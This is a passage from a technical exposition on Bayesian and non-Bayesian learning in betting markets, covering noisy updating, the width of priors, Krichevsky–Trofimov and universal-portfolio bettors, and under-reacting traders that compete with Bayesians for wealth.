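This is negative for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the range the proof covers. By the law of large numbers, the product goes to zero with probability one. At $\eta = 0.1$ the mean is −0.0050, so a piece of evidence typically loses half its influence in 138 rounds and retains 0.7% of it after 1,000.

The product's expected value is still exactly one at all times, because each factor has mean one. Rare cases in which the product can be enormous keep the average up, as with Kelly's gambler who stakes everything on every bet. The probability that the product exceeds one is about 5% after 1,000 rounds and about one in four million after 10,000 rounds.

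The noisy learner's expected log-odds are therefore the same as a perfect Bayesian's. Starting from even odds, both average 28.2 after 1,000 rounds. But the noisy learner's median log-odds are only about 8, roughly what a perfect Bayesian would have after 280 rounds, and they stay there no matter how long the learner watches.

### From forgetting to linear regret

To prove linear regret, one has to show that the noisy learner's log-odds do not go to infinity. The last step of the printed proof relies only on the claim that the log-odds never converge, since both the evidence and the errors keep taking new random values. That is not enough to show that regret is linear, because a perfect Bayesian's log-odds don't converge to a finite number either. They go to infinity, which is why its bets converge to the truth.

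This step follows from the theory of random recursions $x_t = A_t x_{t-1} + B_t$, with $A_t = 1-\eta_t$ and $B_t = (1+\eta_t)L_t$. *Stability of perpetuities in Markovian environment* (Alsmeyer and Buckmann, 2016) reviews the classical results of Vervaat, Brandt, and Goldie and Maller. If the mean of $\ln|A_t|$ is negative and very large values of $B_t$ are rare enough, the distribution of $x_t$ converges to the same stationary distribution from any starting point. Both conditions hold for the noisy learner, whose $B_t$ is bounded.

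Erhardsson (2014), in *Conditions for convergence of random coefficient AR(1) processes and perpetuities*, proves such results by numbering the rounds backwards. This leaves the distribution of $x_T$ unchanged because the rounds are independent and identically distributed. The latest round's evidence then comes first in the sum, and each later term has one more factor multiplying it. These terms shrink exponentially, so the sum converges to a finite random number.

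The learner's expected loss in a round, relative to betting the true probabilities, depends only on its current log-odds. This loss is bounded, and it is positive at any finite log-odds because the wrong model still has some weight. As the distribution of log-odds converges, the expected loss per round converges to a positive constant. Expected regret therefore grows linearly with time.

The realised regret does the same with probability one. If two learners start with different log-odds but see the same states and make the same errors, the gap between their log-odds shrinks to zero along with the product. So the starting point doesn't matter in the long run, and the average loss over time equals the average over the stationary distribution. Any no-regret learner ends up with all the noisy learner's wealth.

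*Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, by Sornette and Cont, describes such processes when both factors and inputs are positive. The logarithm of the quantity follows a random walk that drifts downward, and fresh input pushes the quantity back up whenever it gets close to zero. The learner's fresh input is evidence, which can have either sign, so the log-odds can also cross zero and favour the wrong model.

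The stationary distribution has very heavy tails. *A note on the Kesten-Grincevičius-Goldie theorem* (Kevei, 2015) states and extends a theorem under which the chance of exceeding a large value $x$ typically falls like $x^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the power for which $A^\kappa$ has mean one. The learner's factor $A$ has mean one, so $\kappa = 1$ and the stationary distribution has no finite mean. At $\eta = 0.1$, the learner's log-odds exceed 100 in about one round in 18, yet it favours the wrong model in about one round in 37.

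### Errors that average out

Now suppose the learner misweighs only the new evidence:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + (1+\eta_t)\,L_t$$

This learner's log-odds differ from a perfect Bayesian's by the sum of the terms $\eta_t L_t$. These terms are independent and have mean zero, so their average goes to zero and the log-odds still grow by 0.0282 per round in the long run. At $\eta = 0.1$, the sum of the errors after 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.8, compared with about 7.8 from the randomness of the states alone. Even a learner that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to ignore the observation or count it twice will learn the truth.

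Independent zero-mean noise added directly to the log-odds averages out in the same way, though it can cause long delays. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per round is 35 times as large as the average evidence. After 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is about 32, more than the expected log-odds of 28. After 100,000 rounds, it is about 316, while the expected log-odds are 2,817. Because the log-odds grow in proportion to time, the weight of the wrong model falls exponentially. The total expected loss over all rounds, given the learner's weights in each, is therefore finite with probability one.

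*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) finds a similar robustness in learners with a limited number of memory states. One learner follows a simple updating rule exactly, while another sometimes slips at random into a neighbouring memory state. In the paper's "small worlds", the long-run distribution of actions stays close to Bayesian despite the slips. A slip moves the learner by one step from any memory state, so it resembles noise added to the log-odds.

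An error is harmful because it multiplies the accumulated log-odds. If the learner in the theorem weighed new evidence perfectly and misweighed only its old log-odds, it would forget just as fast. The errors don't have to take only two values, because the logarithm of any positive random factor with mean one has a negative mean, unless the factor is always one.

An error of the same size is harmless if the learner makes it on the scale of probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose the learner moves from its old weights toward the Bayesian posterior, but goes 10% too far or 10% short at random. Once the wrong model's weight is small, it still shrinks by about 2.9% per round on average, compared with 2.8% under Bayes' rule. Always moving only part of the way doesn't stop the learner from learning either. *Non-Bayesian Learning* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2010) shows that learners who under-react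 to observations eventually forecast accurately, while those who over-react may settle on wrong forecasts.

Errors in weighing new evidence average out only if they are unrelated to the evidence. Suppose the learner always gives 20% too much weight to occurrences of state 1 and 20% too little to occurrences of state 2. The average evidence per round then falls from 0.028 to −0.015, so the learner becomes certain of the wrong model. This happens whenever the error is larger than about 13%.

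Multiplicative errors are also harmless if they shrink fast enough. If the sum of their squared sizes over all rounds is finite, the product of the factors converges to a positive value, so old evidence always keeps some influence.

### Discounting the past without noise

A learner can forget old evidence without making any random errors. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, study a learner who multiplies its old log-odds by a fixed number below one before adding the new evidence. Each observation counts fully when it arrives, but its effect then fades exponentially. The learner's beliefs therefore reflect mostly recent events and fluctuate forever, even though its prior gives the truth positive probability.

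Evidence suggests that people make this kind of error. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read short descriptions and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that 70% of the descriptions came from engineers, and the other that 30% did. For any given description, the odds of "engineer" should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group. The average probability people gave to "engineer" was 55% in the first group and 50% in the second, so the odds were only 1.2 times as high. In the model of Benjamin and colleagues, this corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.12 on the prior log-odds.

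With a much milder discount of 1% per round, the learner in the running example has average log-odds of 2.8 and favours the wrong model in about 5% of rounds. *Adaptive Social Learning* (2020) analyses learners who discount old evidence so that they can adapt if the truth changes. If the truth stays the same, their chance of error settles above zero, whereas ordinary learners' chance of error goes to zero.

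Exaggerating old beliefs is not a safe remedy. If the learner instead multiplies its log-odds by 1.01 each round, the weight of early evidence grows exponentially until later evidence can no longer outweigh it. The learner becomes certain of one model, with about a 5% chance that it is the wrong one.

### How small an error is fatal?

Easley and colleagues describe even a tiny zero-mean error as "essentially breaking the learning process". That is correct in the limit, but they don't estimate how much the learner loses per round. The estimates below are rough and original to this reference.

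The learner's log-odds rise by $m$ per round on average. The states contribute a variance of $\sigma^2$ per round, with $\sigma = 0.247$ in the example, and the errors contribute about $\eta^2x^2$. For small steps, one can approximate the log-odds by a continuous process. *Dynamics of the Langevin model subjected to colored noise* (2007) gives the stationary density for a process with constant input and both additive and multiplicative noise. For the noisy learner, the density is proportional to

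$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\eta^2x^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2m}{\sigma\eta}\arctan\frac{\eta x}{\sigma}\right)$$

When $\eta$ is small, the median of this distribution is about $2.9\,m/\eta^2$. Halving the error therefore roughly quadruples the typical log-odds. The density also implies that the wrong model is ahead in a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\pi m/(\sigma\eta)}}$$

of all rounds. Nearly all the loss comes from the rounds when the log-odds fall close to zero or below it. At the median log-odds for $\eta = 0.1$, the wrong model has a weight of less than 0.1%, which costs almost nothing.

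The table gives estimates for the models 0.7 and 0.8. The last column shows how long a Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor with equal starting wealth takes to catch up with the noisy learner in expected log-wealth, if the noisy learner starts with equal weights on its models and loses about $\ln 2$ in log-wealth while learning.

| Error $\eta$ | Median log-odds of the truth | Wrong model ahead | Average loss per round | Rounds until level |
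|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 round in 37 | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 1 in 1,300 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1 in 60 million | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 0.01 | 810 | 1 in $4 \times 10^{15}$ | $7 \times 10^{-18}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

The continuous approximation gets worse as $\eta$ shrinks, so the last row could be several times too high or too low. At one bet per second, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor would need about an hour and a half to catch up with the learner if its errors are 10%, roughly 900 years if they are 2%, and longer than the age of the universe if they are 1%.

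With an error of 10%, the learner loses about as much per round as it would by always betting 0.716, so over the long run it loses more than a learner with a wrong prior whose closest model is 0.71.

Random errors are more dangerous than a steady discount that makes evidence fade at the same typical rate, because an unlucky run of errors can shrink even very large log-odds much faster than usual. At $\eta = 0.1$, random errors put the wrong model ahead in 2.7% of rounds. The equivalent steady discount, which multiplies old log-odds by about 0.995 each round, does so in about 1%. At $\eta = 0.02$, random errors put the wrong model ahead in one round in 60 million, while the equivalent steady discount would do so in about one in $10^{30}$.

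To be negligible, the errors must also be small compared with the gap between the models. If the wrong model differs from the truth by a small amount $\epsilon$, the exponent in the formula for the wrong model's share of rounds is about $1.6\,\epsilon/(\eta\sqrt{q(1-q)})$, where $q$ is the true probability of state 1 and $\eta$ is the size of the errors. The average loss is largest when $\epsilon$ is similar in size to $\eta$. It is then about $0.08\,\eta^2$ per round, or 0.000008 for errors of 1%.

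With a truth of 0.7 and errors of 1%, this worst case occurs when the wrong model is about 0.707. A noisy learner choosing between 0.7 and 0.707 loses roughly a trillion times as much per round as one choosing between 0.7 and 0.8, because it can never gather enough lasting evidence to tell the closer pair apart. This happens even though always betting 0.707 loses far less than always betting 0.8.

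## Would a wider prior solve the problem?

The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor, which takes all the wealth of the Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, is itself a Bayesian. Its prior covers every possible probability of state 1, and its regret grows only like $\tfrac12 \ln T$. So the linear regret comes from the short list of models, not from Bayes' rule. But a Bayesian whose short list happens to contain the truth has constant expected regret and drives the wide-prior Bayesian out of the market.

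### A prior over every distribution

Take a Bayesian that considers every probability $\theta$ of state 1 between 0 and 1, with the prior density

$$w(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

If state 1 occurs $n_1$ times and state 2 occurs $n_2$ times in the first $n$ rounds, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by $\theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_2}$. The posterior is then proportional to $\theta^{n_1-1/2}(1-\theta)^{n_2-1/2}$, a beta distribution with mean

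$$\frac{n_1 + \tfrac12}{n+1}$$

This mean is the Bayesian's bet on state 1, and it is exactly the Krichevsky–Trofimov bet.

The regret follows from the picture of the Bayesian as a fund that gives each model some starting capital. With a continuum of models, the sum over models becomes an integral:

$$R_T = -\ln \int_0^1 w(\theta)\, e^{-T I_{\hat q}(\theta)}\, d\theta$$

When $T$ is large, only models close to the observed frequency $\hat q$ of state 1 contribute. For these, $I_{\hat q}(\theta)$ is about $(\theta-\hat q)^2/(2\hat q(1-\hat q))$, so the exponential is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/T}$. Its area gives

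$$R_T \approx \tfrac12 \ln \frac{T}{2\pi} - \tfrac12 \ln \big(\hat q(1-\hat q)\big) - \ln w(\hat q) = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{\pi T}{2}$$

The learner loses the $\tfrac12 \ln T$ because it spreads capital over models that turn out to be wrong. If state 1 occurs in 700 of 1,000 rounds, the bell curve's standard deviation is 0.014, and models more than a few standard deviations from 0.7 have almost no capital left compared with the best model. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the curve's width, which adds another $\ln 2$ to the loss.

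With $S$ states, the learner has $S-1$ probabilities to learn. The surviving region shrinks in each of these directions, so the regret is about $\tfrac{S-1}{2}\ln T$. After a million rounds, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's regret is about 7 with two states and about 56 with ten, if no state is very rare.

Clarke and Barron proved a general version in 1990. In a smooth family of models with $d$ free parameters, a Bayesian with prior density $w$ falls behind a trader who bets the truth $\theta$ by an expected

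$$\frac d2 \ln\frac{T}{2\pi e} + \tfrac12 \ln\det J(\theta) - \ln w(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly data separate neighbouring models. The prior affects only the last term, which doesn't grow with time. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025), in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, state that if the prior density is continuous and positive everywhere, the Bayesian's worst-case expected loss to the truth is within a constant of the lowest any method can achieve. This holds for well-behaved families of models, as long as the truth stays away from the edges of the parameter range.

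Two Bayesians with different wide priors therefore both survive. If one uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior, the other uses a uniform prior, and the true probability of state 1 is 0.7, their shares of total wealth settle at 41% and 59%, respectively. The uniform prior does worse than the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior when one state is rare. If state 1 occurs in all of the first 1,000 rounds, the uniform prior's regret is 6.9, compared with 4.0 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior.

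### The same Bayesian under other names

Thomas Cover proposed the universal portfolio in 1991. It divides its starting capital evenly among all portfolios with fixed proportions, rebalances each of them every day, and never moves money from one to another. If the assets are Arrow securities, the universal portfolio invests the same way as a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

The method also works for ordinary stocks, with no probabilities involved. In the earlier example, one stock's price never moves and the other's halves and doubles on alternate days. Keeping half the money in each stock, which is the best fixed split, multiplies it by about $4 \times 10^{25}$ over 1,000 days. The universal portfolio ends with about 12% of that amount, so its regret is only 2.1.

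Exponential weights is a standard no-regret algorithm that gives each option a weight proportional to $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is the option's total payoff so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. In the betting market, the total payoff of a fixed bet $\theta$ is the sum of $\ln\theta_{s_t}$ over past rounds. At $\eta = 1$, $e^{\eta G}$ is therefore the product of the probabilities that $\theta$ gave to the observed states, which is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. Easley and colleagues point out that, with $\eta = 1$ and equal starting weights on all distributions, the algorithm is the same Bayesian learner.

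Results in the no-regret literature show that this algorithm's regret is at most about $d \ln T$ on every sequence of states, where $d$ is the number of free parameters. This is twice the $\tfrac d2 \ln T$ expected with independent draws, but it holds even when the Bayesian wrongly assumes that the states come from a fixed distribution. The uniform-prior Bayesian can actually incur this larger regret. With two states, for example, its regret is exactly $\ln(T+1)$ if state 1 occurs in every round. The Krichevsky–Trofimov weights avoid the extra factor of two by putting more capital on probabilities near 0 and 1.

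### What a short, correct list gains

A Bayesian with a finite prior that contains the truth loses only a constant to a trader who knows it. Easley and colleagues prove this from the fact that a Bayesian always has at least as much wealth as any one of its models holds. If the true model started with a share $\lambda^q_0$ of the capital, then on every sequence of states

$$R^{\text{Bayes}}_T \le R^{q}_T + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda^q_0}$$

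where $R^q_T$ is the regret of a trader who always bets the truth. Since the expected value of $R^q_T$ is about $(S-1)/2$, the Bayesian's expected regret is at most a constant.

On an individual sequence, the regret has no fixed limit, because the observed frequencies occasionally stray unusually far from the truth. With two states, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the truth bettor's regret returns to about $\ln\ln T$ infinitely often. However, $\ln\ln T$ is only 2.6 after a million rounds and grows much more slowly than $\ln T$. Any learner whose regret grows like a multiple of $\ln T$ therefore loses all its wealth to this Bayesian, even if the learner is a Bayesian with a wide prior. For example, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor was also using Bayes' rule when its share fell to 7% after 1,000 rounds against the Bayesian with the models 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3.

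A Bayesian loses wealth only once by using a longer list of models. For example, adding a fourth model to a list of three that contains the truth reduces its log-wealth by $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29. A UCB learner with a longer list keeps losing wealth because it never stops trying the wrong options.

Easley and colleagues simulated two UCB learners, one with the options 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other with those three plus 0.5. The learner with three options led at first, but the two were roughly level later. Easley and colleagues describe the learners as forgetting the early gap, but wealth ratios reflect every past gain and loss, so later fluctuations must have offset or hidden it. It is less clear whether both learners would survive. The sum in UCB's regret guarantee is about 82 for the three options and 94 for the four. If actual regret followed the guarantee, the learner with four options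 would eventually vanish.

A Bayesian with $N$ equally weighted models loses at most $\ln N$ to the best of them, so it could use a fine grid, such as the 99 models 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. If the truth is 0.7, this Bayesian loses at most $\ln 99$, or 4.6 units, to the truth, however long the market runs. The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's expected loss to the truth keeps growing and reaches 6.6 units after a million rounds. If the truth is 0.705, which is not on the grid, the Bayesian loses 0.00006 units per round indefinitely. That adds up to 60 units over a million rounds, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor loses only 6.6.

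Whether a wider prior helps depends on which distributions it covers, not on how many models it has. Massari gives the example of a prior containing every probability below 0.4 and every probability above 0.7. This prior has infinitely many models, but if the true probability is 0.5, the Bayesian still loses about 0.02 per round.

### Priors of different dimension

Blume and Easley prove a similar result for two Bayesian traders with continuous priors, one of which covers a set of models with more dimensions than the other. If the truth lies in the smaller set, the trader with the larger set vanishes, meaning its share of wealth is almost certain to be tiny after enough rounds. If the truth lies only in the larger set, the trader with the smaller set vanishes, except possibly for a set of truths that has zero probability under the other trader's prior.

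For example, suppose there are three states. One trader is sure that states 1 and 2 are equally likely and only needs to learn the probability of state 3. The other considers every distribution over the three states. Both use Krichevsky–Trofimov weights. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely, the first trader typically has about 15 times as much wealth as the second after 1,000 rounds, and this ratio grows like $\sqrt T$. If the probabilities of the three states are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the first trader's assumption lowers its log wealth by about 0.0003 per round, and the second trader catches up after about 14,000 rounds.

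Before the market opens, each of these traders is certain that it will win. The first assigns probability one to states 1 and 2 being equally likely. The second assigns probability zero to this, because the distributions with that property form a line in a two-dimensional set, and a line has no area.

A small difference in patience eventually outweighs any difference in dimension, because the effect of patience grows in proportion to $T$, while the effect of dimension grows in proportion to $\ln T$. In the two-state market, suppose the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor saves 95.01% of its wealth each round, while a trader who knows the truth saves 95%. On average, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor catches up after about 49,000 rounds.

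### Choosing how wide to make the prior

The table gives expected regret when the truth is 0.7. Both short lists start with equal weights.

| Prior | After 1,000 rounds | After a million rounds | Loses everything to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and right: 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | No trader, unless one can foresee the states |
| Narrow and wrong: 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 30 | 28,000 | Any no-regret learner |
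| Wide: every probability, with Krichevsky–Trofimov weights | 3.7 | 7.1 | Any Bayesian with a finite list that contains the truth |

A short list does only slightly better than the wide prior when it is correct, but can do much worse when it is wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, the correct list beats the wide prior by 2.1 units, and the wrong one trails it by 26. A trader facing these two possibilities should choose the short list only if it is at least 93% sure the list is correct. Over a million rounds, it should be at least 99.98% sure.

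The case for a wide prior is weaker when the possible error is small. If the wrong list had 0.71 in place of 0.8, a trader would need to be about 98% confident in its short list to prefer it to the wide prior over a million rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this list would beat the wide prior even though it is wrong. A trader can also divide its capital between a short list and a wide prior.

### Objections to widening

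Massari considers the suggestion that a Bayesian should add all mixtures of its models to its prior, and gives three arguments against it.

One drawback of a wider prior is that it slows learning. If the true model is on the original list, a Bayesian that spreads its prior over all mixtures of the listed models loses its wealth to one that keeps its prior on the list alone. Massari shows that the Bayesian with the wider prior also loses to a trader that uses the original list but under-reacts, moving its weights only part of the way toward the Bayesian posterior each round.

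A wider prior adds some regret, but the addition can be small compared with the loss it prevents. Mixtures of the models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 cover every probability from 0.3 to 0.9. If the true probability is 0.7, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over this range has a regret of about 6 after a million rounds, instead of 28,000. The added regret can be larger when there are many models and the market has many states. Mixtures of a hundred models can have up to 99 free weights, and the added regret can then approach $50 \ln T$.

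Massari also points out that some models can't be blended. There is no obvious way to build a model halfway between a regression and a random forest, which predicts by combining many decision trees. But if each model gives probabilities for the next state, the trader can average those probabilities instead. Each set of averaging weights defines a new predictor, and the trader can spread its prior over these predictors.

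Some non-Bayesian rules find a good average of the models without such a prior. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a learner that reacts less to new information as its observations accumulate. They prove that its predictions converge to the mixture of its models that is closest to the truth. But if every model gives state 1 too high a probability, every average of them does too.

A Bayesian gives probability one to the truth being on its list of models, so by its own beliefs it has no reason to widen its prior and expects only to lose money by doing so. In the running example, the Bayesian with the models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 would expect to lose about two units of log-wealth over 1,000 rounds by switching to the Krichevsky–Trofimov weights.

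No calculation based on the Bayesian's own prior can show whether a wider prior would help, because that prior assigns zero probability to the truth being outside its list of hypotheses. But this applies only to a trader that has already committed to the list. Whoever chooses the prior can doubt that the list is complete, and anyone who gives even a 1% probability to its being incomplete already has a prior wider than the list.

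### When the truth is outside a wide prior

Even a continuous set of models can leave out the true distribution. Vituri and Feder study this case in universal prediction, which seeks predictors that do well whatever distribution the data come from. They compare the learner with the closest model in its set. For smooth families and independent draws, they find that the best prior density over the models is asymptotically proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$, just as when the set contains the truth. With two states and every probability allowed, this density gives the Krichevsky–Trofimov weights.

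In one of their numerical examples, the learner's models cover probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, while the true probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Allowing truths outside the learner's range adds only about 0.3 bits, or 0.2 natural units, to its worst-case regret, and this increase doesn't grow with time. For a learner that may mix over all distributions and only has to predict the next outcome after 1,000 observations, worst-case regret rises by about 0.2%.

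A trader also loses wealth because of the closest model's own error, and this loss can be far larger. If the true probability is 0.9, the closest model is 0.75. Betting with that model loses 72 units over 1,000 rounds, so the additional 0.2 hardly matters.

### When the states depend on each other

A prior can include every distribution over the states and still be misspecified if it assumes that the rounds are independent when they aren't. In a market with two states where the last state recurs with probability 0.9, each state occurs half the time in the long run. The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor therefore ends up dividing its wealth almost equally between them, and no fixed bet would do better. But a trader who knows the pattern bets 90% on a repeat and gains 0.37 per round on that bettor. This is about 13 times what a trader who knows the truth gains on the 0.8 bettor in the running example.

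The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor still meets its regret guarantee here, because regret compares it only with fixed bets. Vituri and Feder analyse how a learner that assumes independent draws performs when the states follow a Markov chain, in which each round's probabilities depend on the previous state. They compare this learner with the best fixed distribution for the long run, which is an equal split if the chain is symmetric between the two states.

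If the states almost always alternate, the Krichevsky–Trofimov learner's regret is at most half a unit higher than with independent draws. If the states almost always repeat, the learner does far better than the equal split. When state 1 occurs 1,000 times in a row, the equal split falls 693 units behind a trader who bet everything on state 1, while the learner falls only 4 units behind. In the alternating case, a trader who noticed the alternation would gain nearly $\ln 2$ per round, which both the learner and the equal split miss.

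A Bayesian can widen its prior to include Markov chains. With two states, it can run one Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for rounds that follow state 1 and another for rounds that follow state 2. In the market where each state repeats in the next round with probability 0.9, knowing the pattern would add about 368 to the learner's log wealth over 1,000 rounds, and having to learn both sets of probabilities reduces that gain by about 7.

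The loss from learning rises steeply with longer memory and more states. If there are ten states and the probabilities depend on the last three, the Bayesian has to learn a separate distribution for each of 1,000 possible histories. In a million rounds, each history comes up 1,000 times on average, and the Bayesian loses about 25 units learning ten probabilities from 1,000 observations. Over all the histories, it loses about 25,000 units, nearly as much as the Bayesian in the running example loses over a million rounds by settling on 0.8.

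## Who survives when every trader's model is wrong?

If every trader's models are wrong, the wealth goes to the trader whose predictions fall least short of the true model's per round, who is often not the Bayesian. Massari compares a Bayesian with a more cautious trader who has the same models but moves the weights on them only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. In complete markets with equally patient traders, the cautious trader can take all of the Bayesian's wealth and can never lose all of their own to the Bayesian.

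### Moving part of the way

An under-reacting trader averages its current weights with the weights that Bayes' rule would give. If state $s$ occurs and the trader had bet $p_s$ on it, the new weight of model $k$ is

$$\lambda^k_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\lambda^k + \alpha\,\frac{\lambda^k\,\theta^k_s}{p_s}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ means stronger under-reaction, and $\alpha = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. Unlike the noisy learner's random errors, this error is the same every round.

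In Massari's example, state 1 has probability 0.5, the two models give it 0.4 and 0.7, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Both traders start with equal weights and bet 0.55 on state 1. If state 1 occurs, the Bayesian lowers its weight on the 0.4 model from 0.5 to 0.364, while the under-reacting trader lowers it only to 0.473.

One can rewrite the rule so that it looks like Bayes' rule again:

$$\lambda^k_{\text{new}} = \lambda^k\,\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p_s + \alpha\,\theta^k_s}{p_s}$$

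If we think of the learner as a fund, each model now bets only a fraction $\alpha$ of its capital according to its own probabilities and copies the fund's overall bet with the rest. A model that does badly for a while therefore loses capital more slowly than under Bayes' rule.

Some gamblers do the same thing by staking only a fixed fraction of the amount Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a gambler bets as if it believed a mixture of its own probability and the market's. They simulated 100 of these gamblers, each staking a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with probability 0.5. After 150 rounds the price still hadn't settled. It closely followed the event's frequency, with each round weighted 4% less than the next.

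### Why the Bayesian can't drive it out

Let $P$ be the product of the under-reacting trader's bets on the states that occurred, and $P_k$ the same product for a trader who always bets model $k$. The fund picture implies that $P$ is at least $\lambda^k_0$ times the product of the terms $(1-\alpha)p_s + \alpha\theta^k_s$. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of each term is at least $(1-\alpha)\ln p_s + \alpha \ln\theta^k_s$. Adding these up gives

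$$\ln P \ge \ln\lambda^k_0 + (1-\alpha)\ln P + \alpha\ln P_k$$

and therefore

$$\ln P \ge \ln P_k - \frac1\alpha\ln\frac{1}{\lambda^k_0}$$

The under-reacting trader thus falls behind each of its models by at most a constant factor, on any sequence of states. A Bayesian never ends up richer than its best model, so if the two traders start with equal wealth, the under-reacting trader always has at least $(\min_k\lambda^k_0)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much as the Bayesian. In Massari's example this is $(1/2)^5$, or 1/32. Orseau and colleagues prove the same bound for their Soft-Bayes rule, which updates weights in the same way.

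The under-reacting trader usually does much better than this guarantee. Suppose the true probability is 0.4, so one of the models is right. Both traders then learn the truth, but the under-reacting trader loses about 1.9 units of log-wealth in total while learning, compared with 0.7 for the Bayesian. The under-reacting trader typically ends up with about 23% of their combined wealth.

Massari says the Bayesian and the under-reacting trader learn at comparable rates, because the weight each puts on the wrong model falls exponentially. But in the long run, that weight typically halves about every 4 rounds for the Bayesian and about every 95 rounds for the under-reacting trader.

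### When the Bayesian loses everything

Massari proves that the Bayesian vanishes if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than any single model and the other trader under-reacts strongly enough. In his example, the right mixture puts two thirds of the weight on 0.4 and one third on 0.7. The Bayesian becomes certain of 0.4 because that model is closer to the truth than 0.7.

Whether the under-reacting trader does the same depends on what happens when it has nearly all its weight on 0.4. Each round then multiplies the small weight on 0.7 by about

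$$1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{0.7}{0.4} \quad\text{or}\quad 1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{0.3}{0.6}$$

depending on the state. Under Bayes' rule these factors are 1.75 and 0.5. Their product is less than one, so the weight on 0.7 dies out. At $\alpha = 0.2$ they are 1.15 and 0.9, whose product is greater than one, so the weight on 0.7 recovers whenever it gets small. At $\alpha = 2/3$ the factors are 3/2 and 2/3, which cancel exactly. This is Massari's threshold, and below it the trader never settles on 0.4.

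In general, the average logarithm of these factors is the relative entropy of the closest model minus that of a mixture with weight $1-\alpha$ on the closest model and $\alpha$ on the other. A small weight therefore recovers if a step of size $\alpha$ from the closest model toward the other improves the bet. Too large a step can overshoot the truth and make the bet worse. In the running example, with a truth of 0.7 and models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, a step from 0.8 toward 0.3 improves the bet only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.43.

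The theorem doesn't give the under-reacting trader's loss per round, but we can calculate it for Massari's example. Neither weight has a long-run trend there, so the average logarithm of each weight's growth factor must be zero, and the loss follows from this condition. The table shows the results, along with the guarantee against the Bayesian.

| $\alpha$ | Average loss per round to the truth | Lowest possible wealth relative to the Bayesian's |
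|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.0204 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 1/4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045 | 1/32 |
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 1/1,024 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in $10^{30}$ |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the under-reacting trader typically has more than ten million times as much wealth as the Bayesian after 1,000 rounds.

The result doesn't require independent states. Massari shows that the Bayesian vanishes on any sequence where the other trader's weights stay away from a single model for a positive fraction of rounds. Whether they do depends only on each state's long-run frequency. He says his example works for any frequency between 0.4 and 0.6, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ his condition gives a range of about 0.43 to 0.67. At a frequency of 0.41, for example, the weight on 0.7 goes to zero even with this much under-reaction.

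When the true probability lies outside the range of the models, under-reacting to evidence gains a trader nothing in the long run. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.8 and the models give it 0.4 and 0.7. No mixture of the two predicts better than the 0.7 model alone, so the Bayesian and the under-reacting trader both settle on that model. Each then loses about 0.026 per round in log wealth relative to a trader who knows the true probability, and neither drives the other out of the market.

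### Why it still loses to a no-regret learner

A trader with a constant $\alpha$ keeps reacting to the latest states, so its bet keeps moving around the truth. For two models and a small $\alpha$, this costs roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_s\sum_k a_k\,\frac{(\theta^k_s-q_s)^2}{q_s}$$

per round, where the $a_k$ are the weights of the mixture that equals the truth. In Massari's example the formula gives $0.02\,\alpha$. Stronger under-reaction reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, and Easley and colleagues show that any trader whose regret grows linearly loses all its wealth to a no-regret learner. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor catches up after about 660 rounds.

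Bottazzi and colleagues also prove that the loss goes to zero with $\alpha$ when some mixture of the models equals the truth. Their upper bound on the loss per round is $\alpha/\big(2(1-\alpha+\epsilon)^2\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the probabilities in the models. This upper bound can be too low when there are many states. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and ten models, each almost certain of a different state. The trader then bets on each state roughly in proportion to its recent frequency. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it loses about 0.022 per round, but the upper bound is only about 0.005.

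To remove the linear loss, a trader can choose $\alpha$ to suit the number of rounds. Orseau and colleagues prove that with $N$ models and equal starting weights, Soft-Bayes falls behind the best fixed mixture in hindsight by at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\bar\alpha} + \bar\alpha N T + \ln N, \qquad \bar\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

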